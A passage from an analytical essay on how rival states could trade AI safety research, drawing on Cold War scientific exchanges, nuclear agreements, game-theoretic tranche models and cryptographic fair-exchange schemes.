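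*Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* (Byrnes, 1976) attributes the difference to the nature of the two academies. The Soviet academy controlled almost all of its country's basic research. It picked fields in which Soviet science was weak and assigned people to visit the United States. The American academy was an honorary and advisory body with no laboratories and mainly wanted to help any competent American who wished to go. In 1964 the Americans insisted on leaving the list of fields out of the agreement.

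By the mid-1970s the exchange had reached 167 person-months a year in each direction. It shrank to 50 in the early 1980s, which the National Research Council attributes to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, the exchange's American sponsor. Under a matched quota, a shortage of money on one side reduces the exchange in both directions, and an outsider who sees only the totals could easily mistake the decline for a loss of trust.

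### Equal numbers, unequal benefits

Americans complained for years that they gained less from the exchange than the Soviets did, despite the equal numbers. In 1977 a review panel of the US academy, chaired by Carl Kaysen, considered survey responses from more than 100 American participants. It concluded that Americans had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned, though it expected the balance to even out. The panel still thought the exchange worthwhile, partly because it let Americans keep up with Soviet science. A state with a low k would likewise accept an exchange that benefited its rival more, as long as it also benefited.

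Tsypkin (1986), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called for "strict reciprocity" in access to each country's science. *Unequal U.S.-U.S.S.R. Exchanges*, a column by the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, describes a bill from the early 1980s that would have required the Secretary of State to report the man-hours and funding of each exchange and assess whether the information was equal in value. Officials could have found the man-hours and funding in their files, but to make the assessment they would have had to solve the problem of how to value the information.

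The best evidence on hidden inequality comes from a parallel exchange of university scholars, which Byrnes had helped to run. About 80 per cent of the Soviet nominees worked in science or technology, while only 10 per cent of the American participants were scientists and most studied history, government or literature. Soviet visitors worked at American universities, where most American research took place, but Americans could seldom get into the institutes of the Soviet academy, where most Soviet research took place. Between 1958 and 1969 Soviet scholars went to 62 institutions in 34 cities, while all but 11 of the Americans went to Moscow or Leningrad. Costs also differed, and Byrnes estimates that American universities bore about a third of the programme's total cost, largely because Soviet scientists needed laboratories and equipment.

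Still, a difference in fields doesn't prove a difference in benefit. A historian who wants an archive and a chemist who wants a laboratory may each get what they value most, and the two governments knowingly traded one kind of exchange for another. Washington often withheld approval of the technical exchanges Moscow wanted in order to get the cultural and informational ones it wanted. According to a CIA article from the 1960s, the two countries could not have negotiated the cultural exchanges without the scientific ones. Such trades can leave both sides better off than swapping like for like, but they make it much harder to check whether an exchange is equal. The stronger complaint was about access. Exchanges were counted in months, so an American historian whom officials kept out of the archives counted as much as one who got in.

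When one side thought the other was not giving an equal return, it sometimes retaliated in the same field. In 1961 the Soviet ministry of higher education nominated two nuclear physicists after turning down an American one. The American committee offered to take both if the ministry would accept an American the next year. When the ministry did not answer, the committee refused both physicists, and the following year the ministry placed every American nominee. The same tactic failed in 1963. The ministry rejected three Americans, the committee refused three Soviet scholars in similar fields, and none of the six went abroad.

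Delay was a less visible way to apply pressure. In 1960, while a Soviet court was trying the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane, the ministry held up placements for the autumn and the Soviet academy postponed visits by Americans, though the exchange had nothing to do with the dispute. A late placement can make a scholar lose a term's work without changing the number of people exchanged, and the host can easily deny that the delay was deliberate. Byrnes attributes many other delays to inefficiency. The ministry's reply to one set of American nominations was due in June 1964 and arrived the following March.

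The US academy also retaliated, suspending joint seminars and new projects in February 1980 over the Soviet government's treatment of the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The suspension lasted until 1985, but the academy left individual visits to each scientist's conscience and exempted arms control talks, so the most valuable channels stayed open.

Byrnes, an American administrator with years of grievances, could count nominees, refusals, placements, delays and some of the costs. The Kaysen panel could report what American participants believed they had gained and taught. Nobody had comparable evidence of what Soviet science gained, so neither history could measure what the critics were asking about. Byrnes remarks that the benefits were often invisible and that each side perceived them differently.

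A later evaluation came closer. The National Academies' *Interacademy Programs Between the United States and Eastern Europe 1967-2009* describes a 1989 joint review with the Hungarian academy. Hosts and visitors in both countries returned 73 per cent of 312 questionnaires. Panels with equal numbers of Americans and Hungarians read the responses, examined publications and interviewed 37 people in Hungary. They judged that the exchange had served both countries well, but they were looking for benefits and did not calculate which country had gained more. Two rivals could copy the method, but if the answers set the next exchange rate, respondents would have the same reason as B to understate what they had learned.

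### Steelmakers who kept no ledger

Some competitors trade know-how without a formal unit for measuring its value. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) studied whether engineers at American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces, shared trade secrets. He chose the four largest firms and six others at random, then added an eleventh, Quanex, because people in the industry had told him that it behaved differently. He interviewed managers, mostly by telephone, and asked whether their firms developed know-how that competitors would want, whether they traded it, with whom, and what they held back.

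Ten of the eleven firms reported trading information, sometimes with direct competitors. The eleventh, Quanex, said it had nothing to learn from the others. An engineer with a problem would ring someone he knew at another firm. If the information did not seem vital to that firm, and the caller seemed likely to be useful one day, the engineer he called would help. Some firms trained a competitor's workers for free. Nobody kept an explicit account, but whoever received help felt strongly obliged to return it, and managers were clear that they were trading.

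Von Hippel's explanation closely fits the model used here. Let R be what a firm earns from a piece of know-how that its trading partner also has, and ΔR the extra it would earn by keeping it to itself. Each firm earns 2R if the two swap one secret apiece, and R + ΔR if they don't. Swapping is therefore profitable if R exceeds ΔR, which is the model's condition that b exceeds c. Most of the secrets were small improvements that a competent rival could have worked out in time, so keeping them was worth little. Aerospace engineers told him that they too traded freely, but stopped when their firms were about to compete for a large government contract and resumed once someone had won it.

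The engineers also had a partial answer to Arrow's problem. An engineer who asked for advice could try it at once, and the one who gave it could judge from the questions whether the caller would ever have anything to offer in return. Individual mistakes could be expensive. One firm was earning an extra $140 a ton from a shape that no other minimill could roll, until its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at an industry meeting. Ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make in 1981. Von Hippel expected such errors to even out over many small trades.

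This is less encouraging for rival states. Random errors even out over many trades, but if B understates its gains every time, the errors accumulate. The firms also cared about a rival's success mainly because it cut into their own profits, a loss already included in c. A state with a positive k has a further objection to its rival's success. A firm that felt cheated could also take its questions to others in an industry of about 40 producers, whereas a state with one main rival cannot. Von Hippel could not check what managers told him about their trading, though their accounts agreed with one another. He found that firms in the oil and chemical industries preferred formal licences because their know-how was so valuable, which suggests that informal accounting works best for small items.

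### Choosing a unit

Governments that want to keep a formal account of their disclosures can choose from four obvious units. None removes all of A's fears, which are being cheated, gaining less than B even if B is honest, and giving away more than safety knowledge.

| Unit | What A can check | What A still has to fear |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Whether B's items arrived | B pads the count; B gains more per item; the items reveal too much |
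| Staff time | Whether visitors came and how long they stayed | B gains more per month; visitors see too much |
| Category | Whether B's item is of the agreed kind | B sends a poor example; B gains more from the same kind of item |
| Declared value | Very little | B understates its gain; the declaration itself gives something away |

Counting items is the simplest method and the easiest to cheat, since B can split one report into five. Staff time is harder to fake when people travel, because the host can see them, but for documents the recipient has to rely on the sender's claim. Staff time also measures effort rather than value, and an accident report written in an afternoon may be worth more than a method that took two years to develop. It also doesn't limit what a visitor learns. A panel of the US academy found in 1982 that Soviet authorities had sometimes given exchange visitors information-gathering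 assignments outside their agreed fields. The panel also found that universities and open science accounted for an insignificant part of the technology the Soviet Union was acquiring.

Matching by category, such as trading one accident report for another, limits what the material reveals more than other kinds of matching do, because the two sides can exclude dangerous categories. It does little to prevent unequal gains, since B may learn far more than A from the same kind of report.

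Declared value is the only unit that directly addresses unequal gains, but it tempts states to lie, and even an honest declaration can reveal a weakness. If B says that a test for a certain fault is worth a great deal to it, B is admitting that its systems may have that fault. That admission can harm B more than handing over its own items does.

A workable account would probably combine units. The states could first agree on categories that both consider safe, then set a rough exchange rate within each. At k = 1 in the example, both would accept any rate from 1.2 to 2.25, so they could settle on three for two without either declaring an exact value. At k = 2 the range is narrower, so a rough guess is riskier. Rivals in that position would do better to begin with items that are alike by design, as when American and Soviet teams each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

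## Release in tranches as compliance is observed

Two states can agree on a fair rate of exchange and still come to grief if one hands over its whole share and the other then stops. Releasing the material in tranches limits that loss. The design works like this:

1. The states divide the material into tranches and settle the order of release.
2. They write down the gate for each tranche, and settle who checks it and by when.
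3. One side releases a tranche, or both do.
4. If the check succeeds, the next tranche follows. If it fails, release stops until the other side has put things right.

Suppose A has written twelve tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems. It could give B three of them, then wait until B has run them, reported the results and handed over three tests of its own. With k = 1, c = 1 and b = 3, as in the tit-for-tat examples, each item that B takes without giving anything back lowers A's utility by 5. A therefore risks losing 60 if it hands over all twelve tests at once, but only 15 with the first tranche.

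A can make the next tranche depend on something other than research from B, such as B admitting inspectors or ceasing to build a certain kind of system. This makes tranches more flexible than tit-for-tat or matched disclosure, but A then has to find out what B did, which is harder than counting the items B sends.

### Schelling's small steps

In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling argued for dividing a bargain into small steps. In his example, two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives the same. Whoever gives second could keep the money instead, so neither wants to go first. If they split the million into small contributions and take turns, neither risks more than one contribution at a time. The first contribution also becomes easier to make, because both can see how much they would lose if trust broke down.

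Schelling applied the same reasoning to penalties. A recipient of foreign aid may not believe a government's threat to end all aid over a small misuse of funds, since ending it would hurt both sides. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe, and a few such cuts teach the recipient what to expect. In an exchange of safety research, A could delay a tranche by a month when B's report is late, instead of threatening to end the arrangement.

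B can also cheat in small steps. If A's only response is to end the exchange, B can fall slightly short every time without giving A enough reason to do so. Vague gates make this easier, because both sides would rather overlook a shortfall. Schelling's example was an American promise in 1950 to give more Marshall Plan aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Officials had not fixed the basic allotments, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country had gained or lost aid because of its policies. A gate that requires B to "cooperate satisfactorily" has the same fault, which a requirement for results from three named tests by 1 June would avoid.

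### How fast the tranches should grow

Let each tranche be r times the size of the one before. A now weighs the loss from sharing today against a return next round that is r times as large, so the tit-for-tat condition δ ≥ θ becomes

δr ≥ θ

At k = 1, θ is 0.71. Two states with a δ of 0.6 could not sustain an exchange of equal tranches, but they could if each tranche were 20 per cent larger than the last, since 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, which is above θ. Growing tranches help because the material still to come is worth more than what a state could take now.

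Doubt about the partner is another reason to start small. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a long partnership in which neither side knows whether it can trust the other. The partners jointly set the stakes, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. In one equilibrium they start small, and Watson showed that only this one survives a strong condition on renegotiation. *Starting Small and Commitment* examines the most efficient equilibria of such a partnership. The stakes in these equilibria also generally start low and grow. Untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first.

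A small first tranche has a similar effect in the numerical model. If that tranche is a tenth of the normal size and later ones are full size, a state with k = 2 and δ = 0.9 needs only a 5 per cent chance that B will reciprocate to open the exchange, compared with 50 per cent under tit-for-tat.

This assumes that an untrustworthy B cheats at once. A patient cheat would reciprocate the small tranche in order to steal the large one, and whether it gains by waiting depends on how fast the tranches grow. B does better by cheating now if its δ times r is below θ. Suppose a trustworthy B has a δ of 0.9, while an opportunist that plans to leave soon has a δ of 0.5. At k = 1, the opportunist will cheat on the first tranche as long as each tranche is no more than 43 per cent larger than the last. If the tranches grow faster than that, it has a reason to comply until they are large.

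Real governments are seldom simply good or bad partners. *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses a related game in which one side sets the level of each project and the possible types form a continuum. With many types, A would expect some partners to drop out at each increase, so B's passing one gate is weak evidence of how it will behave at a much larger one.

Starting small also delays useful exchange. If the first tranche is a tenth of full size and each is 40 per cent larger than the last, the states need seven rounds, or nearly two years at one round a quarter, before they reach full size. Over those rounds they share about a third of what they would have shared at full size. That is too slow for material that would prevent an accident next month. *Building Trust: The Costs and Benefits of Gradualism* (2021) reports experiments that varied how much people knew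 about their partners and how much they could gain from trust, and identifies conditions in which gradualism can raise or lower efficiency.

### The last tranche

If both states know which tranche is the last, each has a reason to withhold it, because the other can no longer retaliate by withholding a later one. Since both expect this, each also has a reason to withhold the tranche before it, and so on back to the first. Tit-for-tat fails in the same way when the final round is known. Making each tranche larger than the one before worsens the problem because it puts the most material at the end. If there are five tranches and each is twice the size of the one before, the fifth contains 16/31 of the material, or just over half.

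Shrinking the tranches can avoid this problem for a finite archive, because the condition δr ≥ θ allows r to be less than 1. With δ = 0.9 and k = 1, each tranche can be as small as 79 per cent of the previous one. A would then release about 21 per cent of the archive first, 21 per cent of the remainder next, and so on. There is never a last tranche, and once the remainder is trivial, neither side loses much if the other stops. The first tranche could be 63 per cent of the archive at k = 0 but only 9 per cent at k = 2, so bitter rivals would have to spread the same material over many more rounds.

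A state that doubts its partner and has a fixed archive should therefore release its largest tranches in the middle of the exchange. If research keeps producing new material, the state may not need to make the final tranches smaller.

### When cheating goes unseen

So far, A has learned about each lapse in time to respond in the next round. The detection lag, d, is the number of rounds that this takes. If B can cheat for d rounds before A notices, the punishment arrives d rounds later and B discounts it d times. Honest sharing then requires δ to the power d to be at least θ, or

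δ ≥ θ^(1/d)

The table gives the lowest δ that will sustain equal tranches.

| k | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

At k = 1, a lag of four rounds means B must expect the exchange to last about twelve rounds, up from three and a half.

A could instead wait for each check to finish before releasing more. With quarterly rounds and a check that takes a year, A would then lose one tranche to a cheat instead of four. But B would have no more incentive to be honest, because it would still weigh what it takes today against a punishment a year away. Faster checking helps more than smaller tranches. If A can check only once a year and keeps releasing material in the meantime, even weekly tranches add up to a year's worth before A learns anything.

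Laboratory evidence supports the emphasis on speed. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, people played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and could change their choice at any moment. In most cases the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent. When the experimenters divided the minute into eight periods, players cooperated less than half as much, and cooperation rose almost linearly as the periods became shorter. States can write rules that let them respond to a breach within a day, but they may still need months to detect it.

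### What a gate can show

How long a check takes depends on whether A wants to know that B's disclosure is true, that it is complete, or that B has fixed the fault it describes. A true disclosure may leave things out, and B may describe a fault fully and truthfully without ever fixing it.

The truth of what B shares is the easiest thing to establish, at least when B shares a method. If B supplies a test meant to expose a hidden fault, A can plant that fault in one of its own systems and see whether the test finds it. This might take days and doesn't require A to send staff abroad. An accident report is harder to check, since A would need B's logs or the system that failed.

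No test can prove that B withheld nothing. A can only find evidence that B withheld something, as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, did in 1992. North Korea had declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium only once, but the agency's analysts examined samples and concluded that it had done so more than once. They could show that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium was missing. A narrower promise is easier to check. A promise to disclose every test that B ran on a particular system before releasing it covers a limited set of records and people, unlike a promise to disclose all of B's safety research.

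To learn whether B acted on a warning, A has to inspect B's systems or rely on something visible from outside. Schelling noted that many bargains use such a substitute, as when a firm pays a salesman for sales because it cannot observe effort. A could release the next tranche only after B's system scores well on an agreed test, though B might then train the system to pass the test without fixing the fault. Researchers are working on ways to verify claims about AI systems with less access, but for now the most informative check is usually the most intrusive.

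### When checking exposes too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states make so few agreements to limit weapons, because a state could show that it is complying by letting the other side inspect. But inspections also reveal other information. In their model, monitoring has to be close enough to deter one state from arming in secret, but not so close that the other would rather exploit what it learned than keep the deal. If monitoring revealed only compliance, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. When it reveals much more than that, there may be no level of monitoring that satisfies both sides. An appendix shows that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

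Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted to enter palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Similarly, a government that keeps foreigners out of its AI laboratories might be hiding a breach or protecting unrelated secrets.

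In the numerical model, whether inspection is worth the exposure depends on how much it raises the cost of each disclosure. Suppose that, at k = 1, inspectors cut the detection lag from four rounds to one, but what they see raises that cost from 1 to 2. With the shorter lag, the higher cost raises the threshold θ from 0.71 to 0.88, still below the 0.92 required without inspectors. If the cost rises to 2.5, θ is 0.94 and the states would do better with the slower check. At a cost of 3, the exposure cancels the entire benefit of the exchange and no δ is high enough.

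Negotiators have sometimes found ways to limit what inspections reveal. The talks on intermediate-range missiles first stalled because Moscow refused an American proposal for inspections at any time and place, which American policymakers later decided they could not accept either. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors more limited access. A sensor at a missile plant could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The equivalent for safety research would be a check that returns only a pass or a fail on an agreed test.

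Another option is to limit things that outsiders can already see. The naval treaties between the world wars needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Satellites later made missile silos visible too. AI involves fewer such objects. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships because they are not large objects that look different from their civilian counterparts. The same is true of much AI software. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to give up the civilian ones. A trusted third party could also check each side and report only whether it had complied, provided that neither side could penetrate or corrupt the third party.

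Some claims of danger are also weaker than they sound. When the Soviet leadership re-examined its military's resistance to inspection in the 1980s, it concluded that the generals mostly wanted to hide waste and incompetence. Before A accepts that a check would threaten B's security, it could ask B which secrets are near what A wants to see, and whether B can move them.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. An American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own or manage uranium mines and plants that could produce bomb material, leaving safer activities to governments. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto.

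He presented the plan on 14 June, with American concessions spread over several stages:

1. During the negotiations, the United States would disclose only what other governments needed in order to understand the proposal.
2. After states had ratified a treaty and set up the authority, it would give the authority the further information required for its work.
3. As each stage of control took effect, it would transfer the corresponding American activities to the authority.
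4. Once the whole system was working, including the punishments, it would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, and the authority would hold the full know-how.

Other countries had to open up much sooner. One of the authority's first tasks was to survey the world's uranium and thorium, which meant letting foreigners look for deposits across the Soviet Union.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, and deal with the control system separately. The Soviet Union objected that under Baruch's stages it would give up its secrecy and its own route to a bomb while the United States kept its weapons. It also expected a majority friendly to the United States to decide when each stage was complete. The United States feared that under Gromyko's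 order it would disarm with no way to know whether anyone else was building a bomb.

The commission endorsed the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the great powers never agreed on it. In 1948 Moscow proposed that the ban and the controls take effect simultaneously, and Western governments rejected that as well. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

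*International Control of Powerful Technology*, a review of the years 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. That support did not settle who should go first, and Fearon says states must solve this sort of bargaining problem before enforcement matters. Under each proposal, one side would have taken most of its risk before the other made its main concession. Smaller, alternating steps might have narrowed this gap. For example, the United States could have placed a few bombs in international custody in return for a survey of one Soviet region.

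Better stages might still have failed. A tranche gives the other side a reason to comply only if that side lacks the information in it, and Soviet spies had already obtained much of the bomb's design. American information was therefore worth less to Moscow than Washington supposed. Stalin had also ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he may have been unwilling to stop on any terms.

### The Agreed Framework

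The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva in October 1994, after a crisis over plutonium that the IAEA could not account for. North Korea agreed to freeze a small working reactor, two larger ones under construction and a plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. It would also store about 8,000 used fuel rods under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States would organise a consortium to build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. It would also arrange for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished.

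Under the main condition, the consortium would complete a significant part of the project but deliver the key nuclear components only after North Korea had complied fully with IAEA inspection. Compliance included any steps the agency considered necessary to check the 1992 declaration. North Korea would finish dismantling its old reactors only when the new ones were complete.

This order let both governments begin without first settling the question that had caused the crisis. For eight years inspectors could confirm that the plutonium sites stayed frozen, and the key components stayed out of North Korea. But the reactor project ran years late. The consortium did not pour the first concrete until August 2002, when the stage that would have tested North Korea's declaration was still years away. Some oil shipments also came late, and Washington did not ease many of its economic sanctions until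 2000. North Korea complained that it was keeping the freeze and getting little for it.

The Framework then collapsed within a few months. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. An American delegation raised the matter in Pyongyang in October and reported that North Korean officials had admitted it, though North Korea later denied this. In November the consortium suspended the oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. It then extracted plutonium from the stored rods and tested a bomb in October 2006.

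The detection lag was short for plutonium but several years long for uranium, because inspectors at the frozen sites could not see enrichment elsewhere. Critics say North Korea used the agreement as cover. Defenders answer that Washington gave up a working freeze on plutonium because of an enrichment effort that was much further from producing a weapon. Schelling's advice on small penalties favours the defenders, since a partial cut in oil might have punished the enrichment without ending the freeze. It is far from certain, though, that North Korea would have accepted even a partial cut.

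The fuel rods had also stayed in North Korea, which let it retaliate quickly. This protected North Korea while it waited for its reactors, but it left the other side exposed. An exchange of safety research would have the opposite weakness, because either state could withhold only the next tranche.

### Sharing in return for restraint

In both nuclear cases, one side was to receive technology or information in return for not building something. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain of this kind between two states developing AI, one of which is ahead by some number of discoveries. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause a failure that harms both states. At some unknown point, a discovery produces "transformative AI", after which the winner receives a lasting benefit and the loser suffers lasting harm.

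Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap never changes. The leader keeps the final discovery to itself. If the laggard starts research or the leader fails to share, the race resumes permanently. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without having to develop it, and the leader no longer has to fear losing the race. Both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

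When the everyday benefits of AI are small, such a bargain is easiest if the leader is far ahead, because a distant laggard has little reason to race. When those benefits are larger and the stakes of winning are high, the bargain can work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both states cooperate when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more, the leader prefers not to share. If the harm from losing is only a quarter as large, the leader refuses to share at every gap because it has too little to fear from a race.

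The leader could offer money instead, and for some parameter values in the model only payments work. But payments let the technology gap grow, and once the laggard is too far behind to race, the leader may have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will race while it still can. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to resume racing is believable, which gives the leader a reason to release the next tranche.

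Stafford and Trager also relax the assumption that each state can see what the other does. If the laggard can do research in secret, the bargain still holds in some cases, such as when failures are harmful enough to make secret work unattractive. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the states can use a fixed schedule, with one release every set number of periods. This arrangement can break down even if neither state cheats, because a leader that has had bad luck may have nothing new to release, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is withholding discoveries.

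Several of the model's other assumptions favour agreement. It assumes that technology the leader has tested carries no risk of failure when the laggard uses it. It also assumes that both states understand what counts as one unit of knowledge, although the paper suggests practical substitutes such as releasing all research up to a certain date. Neither state in the model can invest in making its systems safer, so the results apply more to exchanging AI technology in general than to exchanging safety methods. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which presents a companion model, finds that when two states are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A tranche that helps it catch up could therefore put another dangerous system into use, which is a reason to share methods for controlling systems before methods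 for building them.

The hardest assumption to accept is that a great power would permanently give up the biggest prize. Stafford and Trager point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the core ban by the end of 1966, but added firmer promises of civilian cooperation after other governments objected that the treaty asked far more of them than of the nuclear powers. The evidence on what these promises achieved is mixed. Some studies Stafford and Trager cite find that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, but one of these also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

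Many of the states that accepted the treaty also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that such states can take risks that major powers would not. China or the United States would have no comparable protector if it stopped developing advanced AI and the other side broke the bargain. A limited version, in which each gives up one dangerous line of work but keeps the ability to resume it, seems more plausible between them. They would still need someone to manage the schedule, check that the conditions for each release have been met, and pass on the technology. The paper proposes an institution modelled on the IAEA for this role.

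## Neutral intermediaries

An intermediary between rival states can do four separate jobs, and some need far more trust than others. A courier who can't open the envelope only has to be trusted to deliver it, while an expert who reads the contents could copy them, misjudge them or show them to someone else. An institution like the one Stafford and Trager propose would do several of these jobs at once.

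| Job | What goes in | What comes out | What both sides must trust the intermediary to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying messages | An idea, question or offer | The same message, delivered to the other side | Deliver it accurately and discreetly |
| Holding items until both arrive | One item from each side | Both items or neither | Release them together and keep no copies |
| Checking without passing on | One side's item and an agreed standard | A pass, a fail or a short finding | Judge well and reveal nothing else |
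| Pooling reports | Reports from many contributors | Totals, trends and warnings without names | Remove the names and guard the originals |

Of the intermediary's four jobs, carrying messages requires the least trust but also achieves the least. It helps mainly at the start, when each state wonders whether the other is interested but doesn't want to ask first. For example, Americans used a 1963 meeting of Pugwash, an unofficial conference of scientists, to tell Soviet colleagues about locks for nuclear weapons. For the other three jobs, the states must give the intermediary the research itself or something computed from it.

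### Holding both items

Under tit-for-tat, A gives B an item now and hopes to get one back in the next round. If A and B instead deposit their items with an intermediary that releases them only when it has both, A can't give up its item without getting B's. With c = 1 and b = 3, each state gets 2 from a completed swap and 0 from a failed one, whatever its k, because neither gains more than the other. Neither state needs to expect another round, so the swap works even in the last round, where tit-for-tat fails.

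This assumes that the files are genuine. If A deposits a worthless file and the intermediary passes it on, A gains 3 and B loses 1, which is worth 3 + 4k to A. Suppose the intermediary catches a fraction q of worthless files and cancels those swaps, with no further penalty. A then does at least as well by being honest if 2 ≥ (1 − q)(3 + 4k). The intermediary must therefore catch at least 33 per cent of worthless files at k = 0, 60 per cent at k = 0.5, 71 per cent at k = 1 and 82 per cent at k = 2. These are the same as the values of θ from tit-for-tat, where the value of the next round deters cheating instead of the chance of getting caught.

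*Fair Exchange*, a survey by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner of methods for swapping digital goods, explains why the intermediary has to check the items before passing them on. In its example, two strangers want to reveal their identities to each other. If each checks the other's identity card only after receiving it, a cheat can send a weather forecast instead of a card and still learn who the honest person is. An intermediary that looks at both cards first would catch this, but might not catch a cheat who sends somebody else's valid card. In safety research, the equivalent of sending somebody else's card would be sending a real test for a system that nobody uses any more.

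The intermediary also has to know what to look for. Each side could write a program to check the other's file, but Pagnia and colleagues describe two ways to abuse this. A's program could secretly send B's file to A and then report that the file failed the check. Or B could read A's program in advance and make a file that passes, such as a meaningless text containing all the right keywords. The intermediary can run the programs in a sealed environment that blocks outside communication, or offer a fixed set of checks of its own. Neither remedy helps if the file's description is vague. An intermediary can run a test that supposedly exposes a named fault, but it can't mechanically confirm that a paper contains "important insights".

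This arrangement works poorly for urgent warnings. Waiting for a matching deposit delays them. The receiver can also claim that a warning arrived too late to be useful, and the intermediary cannot verify whether that is true.

### Why two rivals can't simply swap

In general, even clever cryptography can't make the intermediary unnecessary. Pagnia and colleagues credit the proof to Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi, who published it in 1980.

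Suppose A and B take turns sending messages under rules meant to guarantee that either both end up with the other's file or neither does. At some point, a message from B finally gives A enough to read B's file. B doesn't trust A, so it will send that message only if it can already read A's file. But then B could stop before sending it, leaving A unable to read B's file, so the rules don't guarantee a fair swap.

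Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved a related result about an even simpler task, in which two computers exchange messages to agree on a random bit, 0 or 1. A cheating computer can follow the rules until it sees which result is likely, then stop if that result is unfavorable. The honest computer must still produce a bit, and the cheat's choice of when to stop biases it. If honest computers always agree, then in any scheme with r rounds some cheat can shift the probability of a given result by at least 1/(8r + 2). This minimum is about 1.2 percentage points with ten rounds and 0.12 with a hundred, so adding rounds can shrink the cheat's advantage but never remove it.

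Since the fair coin is impossible, there is also no general method for two parties to learn a jointly computed answer at the same moment. If there were, they could each supply a random bit, compute whether the bits match and use the answer as a fair coin.

*Two Party Fair Exchange* (Dalton, Thomas and Cheung, 2023) challenges the belief that a fair exchange needs an arbitrator. A very short proof supports that belief, so anyone designing a real exchange should first find out which of the proof's assumptions the paper drops.

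### Revealing a key one bit at a time

One way around the problem is to accept a small amount of unfairness. A and B encrypt their files, swap them, and then reveal their keys one bit at a time. If one side stops, both are missing about the same number of bits and can find the rest by trying every combination.

Pagnia and colleagues point out that this works only if both sides have similar computing power. Suppose the keys are 128 bits long and A could search through the last 40 bits, about a trillion combinations, in a month. If B's computers are a thousand times faster, B can search through 50 bits in that time. B could therefore stop the exchange when 50 bits are missing and read A's file in a month, while A would need more than eighty years to read B's. AI rivals compete over computing power, among other things, so this method suits them badly. Even with equal computers, A can't know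 whether B has given up or is running the search.

Releasing the files themselves in small pieces avoids the race between computers, but the pieces must be nearly equal in value. This brings back the problems of valuing the research and of the last tranche.

### A referee who usually has nothing to do

A more practical approach is to call on the intermediary only if one side cheats or its computer fails. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed such a method in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*. They intended it for things like electronic cheques and airline tickets, but it also works for encrypted data.

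Suppose A has a test that exposes a hidden fault, B has a report on an accident, and both trust an intermediary, N. A simplified version of the method would go like this:

1. A and B agree on what each file must contain.
2. A encrypts its file and locks the key so that only N can open it. It sends the encrypted file and the locked key to B. B then does the same with its own file.
3. A sends B its key, and B reads the test.
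4. B sends A its key, and A reads the report. N has done nothing.
5. If B keeps its key back after step 3, A takes B's locked key to N and hands over its own key as well. N opens B's key for A and keeps A's key available for B. B can do the same if A stalls after step 2.
6. If B never answers A's first message, A can ask N to cancel. N will then open nothing for either side.

B gains nothing by stopping after step 3, since A can get the report from N anyway. Earlier versions depended on deadlines, which left one side waiting if they were too long and exposed the other to cheating if they were too short. In Asokan and colleagues' method, either side can end the exchange fairly by contacting N, without the other's help.

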